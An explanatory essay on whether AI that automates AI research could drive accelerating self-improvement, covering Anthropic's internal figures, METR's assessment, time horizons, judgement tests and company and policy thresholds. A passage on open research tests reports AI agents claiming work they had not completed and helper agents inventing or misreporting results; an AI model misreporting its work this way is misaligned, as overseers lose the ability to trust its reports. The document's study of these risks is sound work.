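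The first source of friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on test data, but a model that scores better is not always more useful to people. The best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. He also recalls that automatic searches for network designs caused excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed his job.

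The second is that extra agents add less and less. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs. If Lambert is right, much of that workforce would duplicate work or wait for experiments to finish.

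The third obstacle is politics. Companies will not let AI agents use billions of dollars' worth of computing without human approval, and managers will keep arguing about which projects should get it. Lambert considers this a lesser obstacle, but one that better models will never remove.

Only the first friction is about generality. A machine with every human ability would still duplicate work if it ran in a million copies, and it would still have to request computing power. The limit on how many tasks a person can assign would matter less if an AI assigned them, although Lambert expects models to reach the same limit soon.

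Losses from friction do not rule out acceleration either. If the left side of the condition for acceleration would be 1.5 without friction, and friction removes a fifth of it, the remaining 1.2 is still enough. Lambert's forecast depends on the size of these losses, which he does not estimate. He argues from experience of how hard models are to train, which is useful evidence about the present but a weaker guide to what much better models could do.

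### How far an acceleration could spread

An acceleration might stay within AI research. This would require a system, or a set of services, that could improve every costly part of AI development, but nothing beyond that. Ord points out that common growth models describe a "labour explosion", in which the amount of AI work multiplies, and do not model rising intelligence. Even a confined acceleration would affect the outside world. Cunningham and colleagues consider this outcome more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. They expect it to bring rapid progress in software, mathematics and perhaps computational chemistry, while messier fields lag behind. Chan and colleagues think such a lag would give society more time to respond. But they also think AI could become superhuman early in some fields, including cybersecurity, where narrow skill is enough to do great damage.

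The acceleration could also spread to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a narrow system that, while pursuing higher benchmark scores, discovers how to learn from very few examples and keep learning after its release. Such a method could be as useful in medicine as in coding. Alternatively, an AI that was good only at AI research could build a specialised system for each field, as in Drexler's account. Either way, the first system would not need general ability, but it would need data from the other fields and a reliable way to judge the results. People could provide both, but this would slow the process down.

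Greater ability in a field would not automatically speed up progress in it. Chan and colleagues note that even AI that is generally better than humans might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time.

Growth that depends on robots, factories and power stations requires the most generality. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production respectively. AI would probably take over software first, where the delays are shortest, and chip production last, where they are longest. If the software loop is too weak to run away alone, it might still run away when combined with one or both of the others.

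A specialised AI could do much of the work on chip technology, but building factories and power stations also takes physical skill and dealings with suppliers, officials and neighbours. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. If people kept doing this work, AI would not need the skills for it, but their pace would limit growth. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* avoids the difficulty by assuming a "true AI worker" from the start.

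Broad capability matters to the feedback loop even before robots are involved, because an AI that is useful to more customers can finance more of its own improvement. Skill at AI research is enough if the software loop is strong enough on its own. Otherwise, an AI that could only do AI research might not earn enough to make up the shortfall. Broad skills matter here because of the revenue they bring, though, and a company that sold only coding tools could still buy a great many chips, especially if investors expected the acceleration to continue.

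## How much of AI research can AI do now?

The growth models depend on the automated share of AI research, and Anthropic has published something close to an estimate of it. The company estimates that Claude, supervised by people, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Other evidence comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and from researchers who gave AI agents long tasks or whole research projects. AI does very well at the parts of research that a program can check, such as making code run faster. It is much weaker at choosing questions and abandoning failed approaches.

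### Anthropic's own figures

Code is the easiest part of AI research to count. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted, up from a few per cent before February 2025, when it released the coding tool Claude Code. The share was more than 90% in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which draws on a securities filing.

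These shares do not measure how much faster the work goes. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The figure in the filing for the third quarter was more than 45 times. It is hard to believe that real productivity rose fivefold from one quarter to the next, so the amount of code is a poor guide to it.

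Surveys have a similar weakness. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026 was the median answer of 130 people on its research teams, and the company expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research writes that a literal fourfold gain could mean AI helps as much as if employees did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood thought this very unlikely.

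Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and engineering work. Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories of task, weighted them by staff time, and used its own models as raters. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, put "leads" in quotation marks. The word needs care because a task that Claude leads can still take up much of a supervisor's day.

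Weighting by time stops a rare task from counting as much as a common one. Suppose a company's staff spend 50% of their time writing code, 30% running experiments and 20% choosing what to work on. If AI leads only the coding, the weighted estimate is 50%, although AI leads one category in three. But time is an imperfect measure of importance. A research director may decide in an afternoon what a hundred people will do for the next six months, and that afternoon hardly affects the weighted estimate.

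Using models as raters makes it practical to cover hundreds of categories, but the models may favour themselves. When Epoch AI tried models on its own work in November 2026, they preferred their own output to better work by people. That trial is a reason to check the 26% against human ratings, but not to dismiss it, because the trial did not involve Anthropic's rating system.

Even taken at face value, the 26% figure implies a limited effect on the pace of research. In Tadepalli's model, fully automating 26% of research tasks multiplies research effort by at most 1.35 if more work on one task cannot make up for less work on another. With the elasticity of substitution Tadepalli uses, the maximum is about 2.2. The comparison is rough because people still supervise the tasks Claude leads, and Claude helps with many tasks that people lead.

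Anthropic has tested Claude on separate parts of the research process too. It gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast.

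In a more open experiment, agents running on Claude investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost roughly $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

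Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the staff. The rise between models is more informative, though here again Claude was the judge.

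### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, which interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

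Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
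|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same question under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the 95% interval accounts only for error in each model's score. It does not account for the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty, which can move the estimate as low as 1.1. METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The scores of the newest unreleased models make a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. But Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which may make later progress look faster than it was.

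METR offers two explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the first explanation is right, the 1.9 is an overestimate.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. Factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace had doubled with AI, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace without it.

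The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed on the answer. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even when staff work faster, they still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

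Most of the acceleration came from AI helping researchers rather than working alone. According to a summary by the non-profit Globaia, AI could not yet do very important work entirely on its own in the parts of training that matter most, although researchers described "signs of life".

Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The public evidence for a doubled pace is therefore largely a benchmark estimate that could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. METR had stronger evidence,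 but outsiders cannot judge how much stronger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

### Does a faster pace mean an explosion is likelier?

A doubled pace could mean that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, or that progress will keep accelerating after it does. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats these as separate conclusions. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote two of the studies that start from full automation, takes METR's findings as strong evidence for the first, because AI was already better at research than he had realised and was improving faster. He takes them as only moderate evidence for the second, which depends on a loop with three links:

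1. More capable AI supplies more research labour.
2. More labour increases total research effort.
3. More effort makes AI more capable.

Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to think, because a moderate rise in the capabilities index had brought a large increase in labour. The second link depends on whether a shortage of experiments holds research back. Computing power had not been growing any faster than before, so if it were a strict bottleneck, the extra labour should have made little difference. The pace doubled, which is evidence against a strict bottleneck. But computing power could still become a bottleneck later, or many better algorithms may appear only when training runs get bigger. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but an explosion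 might take much longer than that.

Davidson raised his estimate of the third link only slightly. Some of the recent speed-up, such as the gains from reinforcement learning, happened because improvements had become easier to find. He argues that anyone who accepts that progress is faster but doubts that AI caused it should put more weight on this link.

New staff may have caused much of the speed-up, as one of METR's interviewees thought. If so, the evidence still supports the second link, because more people produced faster progress without faster growth in computing power. But it doesn't support the claims that AI supplies the labour or that ideas have become easier to find. And if the true speed-up is close to a factor of 1.1, there is little to explain. Davidson thinks an explosion "could go either way". He adds that full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast even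 if progress never accelerated further, and he does not think the world could handle that.

### How METR measures time horizons

Time horizons allow comparisons between models from different companies over several years. METR first asks people with suitable expertise to do a set of tasks, mostly in software and reasoning, and records how long they take. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), this time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. METR then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures, which one can write as

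chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If k is 1 and h is 40 hours, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 10-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 160-hour task.

A 40-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model may need far less time. It applies only to the kinds of task in the test, so it does not mean that the model can do a week of anybody's job.

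Claude 3 Opus could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours. METR kept running out of long tasks, so in January 2026 it enlarged the set and re-estimated 14 models. Most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). Within months, METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure.

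METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and used much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold a year, compared with about sevenfold at the 131-day doubling time Tadepalli used. The human times for the longest tasks are estimates, so the newest horizons are less certain than the early ones.

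Progress may also be slower on work that programs cannot check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, but Epoch had only about a year of earlier results for that test, too little to detect a change reliably. The exception still matters because these problems are closer to AI research than most benchmarks are.

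### Tests of judgement

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

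Someone designing an evaluation has to decide which ability is worth measuring, foresee how a model might score well without having it, and judge whether the result would tell researchers anything new. An evaluation can be pointless even if its code runs perfectly. METR's staff are good judges of evaluations because they design them for a living, but they may also be strict. Many evaluations proposed by people would presumably be of no use to METR either, so the score of zero would be easier to interpret alongside a score for human designers.

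Epoch AI's November trial covered a wider range of work. No model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

The trial also showed that models with similar benchmark scores can differ considerably in how useful they are to a research organisation. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on Epoch's own work Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

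### Giving agents a whole research question

The most detailed test of open-ended research is in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from Princeton University. The team wanted an alternative to fixed scores and conference review, because fixed scores suit only verifiable tasks and conference review is unreliable. When NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only those accepted.

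The team gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model have changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model fees, graphics processors for experiments, and full web access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a top conference.

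They rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 and the detector paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They criticised the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing, but gave the personas paper 3 out of 4 for originality. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak acceptance.

The agents were much better at engineering than the collaborators had expected. Nine of the eleven who made a prediction thought the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. Instead, the agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

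Both agents ran into trouble when those ideas failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches to the detector and dropped them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying a new approach, it argued that no such detector could exist, which one of the authors called "a huge leap".

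Feedback did not help the agents change their approach. Each agent could ask a separate copy of the model to review its draft, but over about fifteen rounds of revision the reviewer never recommended acceptance. The reviews mentioned many of the faults the human authors later found, but mixed serious faults with trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model fees unspent.

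To check whether the model or its scaffold had caused the failure, the team repeated the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool. This agent found a set of real data, which the first agent had mostly worked without. But it used up its budget in just over two days without reserving enough for the decisive experiments, and again contributed nothing new.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence will come soon. These problems could more easily explain a narrow rejection than scores as low as 1 and 2. A more serious limit is that models have improved since. The team also could not test what was then Anthropic's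 strongest model, because the company had restricted the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

*Into the Unknown* (October 2026), a larger test that included some newer models, gave nine agents 15 open scientific problems each. Almost every score was zero under strict grading. Under a more lenient standard, GPT-6 Astra came close on four problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on three each. In 68 of the 135 submissions, the agent claimed work it had not completed. The Princeton team found no such claims in its final papers, perhaps because it had told the main agent to check its helpers' results. That agent caught five cases in which a helper had invented or misreported something.

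Agents can also choose their own research questions, but so far they choose modest ones. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent repeatedly picked a question, did the research and revised the paper with no scientific help from people. AI reviewers, which nobody had calibrated against human decisions, rated the papers at or near the standard of a workshop but below that of a main conference. They gave the papers low marks for novelty and generality.

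### A lasting gap or a closing lag?

Much of this pattern comes from training, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then people may disagree. An agent that writes ten thousand programs and has each one timed learns far more than it would from a handful of finished research projects.

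AI reviewers could supply the missing scores, and if they reliably recognised good research, those scores could be used to train models to produce it. In the Princeton experiment, the AI reviewers agreed with the human authors that the two papers should not be published. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

The evidence may mean that current models lack something general that research requires. Kirgis and colleagues link the agents' failure to change course to a wider tendency of language models to accept the premise of a question. They also mention an experiment in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times, kept notes on what they had learned, and did not improve. If models cannot learn from their own failures, practice on more verifiable tasks may not help. Anthropic accepts that more computing power and data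 might not produce good judgement, and that it might need a new idea as significant as the transformer.

The other reading is that judgement is improving later than coding did. Anthropic compares it with explaining jokes and solving riddles, which models were bad at for a time and then learned. Claude's improvement from 51% to 64% in choosing the next step fits this view. So does its success rate on the most open-ended coding sessions, which rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76%. Claude itself judged both results, however. The board-game result is also already dated, because it involved models older than GPT-6 Astra, which worked out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people.

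The evidence for a lag is weaker in research itself. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on those games and GPT-6 Astra almost solved them, but Astra came close on only one more problem than Sol in *Into the Unknown*. Comparing several generations of models on the same judgement tests would be the best way to tell the two readings apart, and the Princeton team plans to repeat its experiment with newer models.

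The difference matters less if AI research seldom needs such judgement. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, at which Claude now excels. Even if Claude never learned to choose good questions, each researcher could direct far more work. That would speed up research, and METR's findings suggest it already has. But in Tadepalli's model, progress could not keep accelerating if some of the work always needed people.

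## Where do developers and policy proposals draw the line?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each set thresholds for how far AI may take over or speed up AI research before the company must take extra precautions. These thresholds measure skill at AI research or the speed of progress, not general intelligence. Several policy proposals instead restrict general systems and allow specialised ones, so the two kinds of rule apply to different systems.

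### Company thresholds

The thresholds in the table come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2026) still called that framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

| Company | Threshold in brief | What it measures | What crossing it triggers |
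|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Skill | Security projects, monitoring of all AI development, risk reports with outside review |
| Anthropic | AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | Speed | The same |
| Google, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Speed | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
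| Google, automation | A model can do all the work of any AI research team at a similar cost | Skill | The same, with a higher level of security |
| OpenAI, High | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer | Skill | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months | Skill or speed | Safeguards during development as well |

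If AI doubled a company's rate of progress, the company would meet Anthropic's speed threshold and probably Google's, which has no specific figure, but it would be far short of the speed in OpenAI's Critical level. An AI that replaced a whole research staff would need many different skills, but only those used in AI research.

Anthropic's doubling is harder to reach than it sounds. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples its training computing and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the pace, it would make two normal years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that doubling researchers' productivity would not count, which an earlier wording had left unclear.

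Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work. Her reasoning, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets it out, has three steps:

1. If computing grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. If experiments and human work matter equally for better algorithms, speeding up only the work has a weaker effect. The work must go four to nine times as fast.
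3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months the figure might be about ten.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the equal weights in the second step. But if it is even roughly right, a company could make its researchers several times faster without crossing Anthropic's line.

Crossing the line does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which include security that could resist most state-backed thieves and controls that even Anthropic's chief executive could not bypass.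 Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations alone, but it does commit to an outside review whenever a risk report covers a model above the threshold and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk.

Google also allows itself to keep developing a model that has crossed either of its thresholds. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, only before release or high-risk use inside the company. To judge whether a model has reached the thresholds, Google relies partly on its own record of progress, since it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does. That is sensible, but it leaves outsiders little to check. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the April update, objects to this reliance on internal judgement.

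OpenAI's Critical level has the strictest written consequence. The company must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. But *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the framework never defines those safeguards, and that for GPT-5.5, OpenAI had outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement.

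### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, even after an update that took account of changes Anthropic planned. The evidence included a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, persuaded it.

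In August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of Anthropic's 186-page report, notes that the company was less sure of this rating than before, because its models now scored too high on its best task-based tests for the results to be informative.

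METR reviewed a private version of the August report during its stay at the company. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

Anthropic's position changed quickly in the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in late September. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the doubling threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's public findings that the company had already met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold.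 A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not.

Zinner explains that both statements can be true. The policy counts a doubling that the company observes *or expects*, and Anthropic based its decision on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A forecast gives earlier warning than a measurement, but outsiders can hardly check it when much of the evidence is confidential.

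### Acceleration before full automation

One of METR's criticisms in February was that Anthropic's argument did not account for a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research. In Tadepalli's model, automating 90% of research can raise its output tenfold, and that increase could happen without crossing a threshold set at full automation.

Acceleration before full automation also shortens the time left to prepare. Suppose a company expects full automation in four years and plans to finish its security work in three. If AI doubles the pace of progress after the first year, the remaining three years of progress take eighteen months. Full automation then arrives after two and a half years, six months before the security work is done.

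Anthropic used to have a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February it decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. The current policy has no equivalent threshold, although Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured ones. Google's acceleration level and OpenAI's High level both come before full automation.

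Speed thresholds, by contrast, give a late warning, because it takes months of results to establish that progress has become faster. Speed is also hard to measure precisely. Even METR, with its unusual access, could not say for certain whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A test of skill can give a warning before the acceleration happens, but only while the test is still hard enough. Using both, as all three companies do, is therefore better than relying on either alone.

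### Proposals based on generality

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and argues against building systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He would permit powerful tools that lack at least one of these properties. AlphaFold, for example, is highly capable but narrow, and a self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. He argues that a system with all three properties could replace people rather than help them, and would be much harder to control.

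He proposes enforcing the line through legal liability and limits on computing, including a cap of 10²⁷ operations for training a model. He also objects to self-improvement directly. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) quotes him calling the move towards fully autonomous AI research "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

Draft treaties also try to restrict general AI while allowing specialised systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft international agreement in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about three times what GPT-3 took and far less than the leading models use. The draft allows exceptions for fields such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and it would restrict research that makes AI training more efficient. *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI,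 would also prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems, whether or not they are general.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that developers pace frontier development. His plan, "Pacing the Frontier", includes evaluators who work inside AI companies. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept such evaluators even if other companies don't, but will adopt the rest of the plan only if the whole industry does. Most of the plan therefore depends on Anthropic's rivals agreeing to it, so the company could cross its own research threshold in November without having to slow down.

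### Three test cases

Three imaginary systems show how much depends on the choice of rule. The first is a small vision model that finds targets for a drone. The second is a factory maintenance assistant that answers questions about repairs but runs on a leading general-purpose model. The third is an agent that writes and tests AI training code better than any human and can do nothing else.

| Rule | Drone's target recogniser | Maintenance assistant | Training-code agent |
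|---|---|---|---|
| Can replace the whole research staff | Not caught | Caught only if the underlying model can | Not caught if people must still choose the questions |
| Doubles the pace of AI progress | Not caught | Caught only if the underlying model does this elsewhere | Caught if its code has that effect |
| Combines autonomy, generality and intelligence | Not caught | Depends on whether the rule covers the product or the model | Not caught, because it is not general |
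| Exceeds a cap on training computation | Not caught | Caught if the underlying model exceeds the cap | Caught only if training it took that much |
| Improves other AI systems | Not caught | Not caught while it only helps with repairs | Caught |

The recogniser passes every test, which is reasonable for rules about self-improvement. It cannot help to build its successor, however well it finds tanks.

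The maintenance assistant is harder to classify. Its instructions may limit it to answering questions about pumps, so a regulator who examined only the product would see a narrow tool with little autonomy. But the same model could be running thousands of research agents inside its developer. Company frameworks handle this better than a rule about products would, because the assessment covers the model and how the company uses it.

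The training-code agent shows a gap in the rule against combining all three properties. It is autonomous and highly capable but not general, so it would count as a tool under Aguirre's definition. Yet in Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress in algorithms can accelerate without broad ability. An exemption for specialised systems could therefore cover a system that might drive the self-improvement loop.

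A defender of the rule can reply that no such agent exists, because today's best coding agents run on large general-purpose models that a cap on training computation would cover. This works for now, but a company could use a large model to train a smaller specialist that stayed below the cap. ControlAI's prohibition would cover that specialist because it depends on what a system does. However, it could also cover much ordinary software development, unless the law specified how much help counts as improving an AI system.

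### Defining generality in law

A law that restricts general AI has to define which systems are general, and researchers do not agree on how to measure this. A stricter way of combining the same test results more than halved GPT-5's score for general intelligence, and a company near the legal limit would have an incentive to prefer the stricter method. It could also divide one system into several specialised services, like those Drexler imagined, and argue that none is general.

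The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. That leaves a lot to interpretation, so the European Commission added a rule of thumb in 2025. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ operations and the model can generate language, images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, even if its training exceeded that figure.

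The European definition shows that a law can define generality, at least roughly. Courts often apply imprecise terms such as "reasonable care", and an imprecise definition can still separate a chess engine from ChatGPT. But a fixed computing threshold becomes less suitable every year as algorithms improve. If they become 2.5 times as efficient annually, the average of the estimates Tadepalli used, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today will need about 10²³ in five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold or slow efficiency gains, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft tries to do.

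### Harm without self-improvement

A second objection is that narrow military systems can kill many people without improving themselves. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The system could do little besides track and attack things in the air. Today's vision models let a small team select targets far faster than people used to, so a software mistake can affect many decisions before anyone notices.

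The objection shows that narrow AI is not necessarily safe, but it does not show that a self-improvement threshold is in the wrong place, because a rule about runaway progress can coexist with rules about weapons. The companies' frameworks already work this way. Google has separate thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for cyberattacks and for manipulation, and a model can cross one without being able to do AI research.

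In its research threshold, Anthropic names weapons development among the fields where automation could threaten international security. For now, the company evaluates only AI research, on the grounds that it is easier to assess and that faster AI progress could bring the other dangers sooner.

The separate rules for weapons are often missing or weak. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not cover a military drone's target recogniser. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it did not require a person to approve each target.
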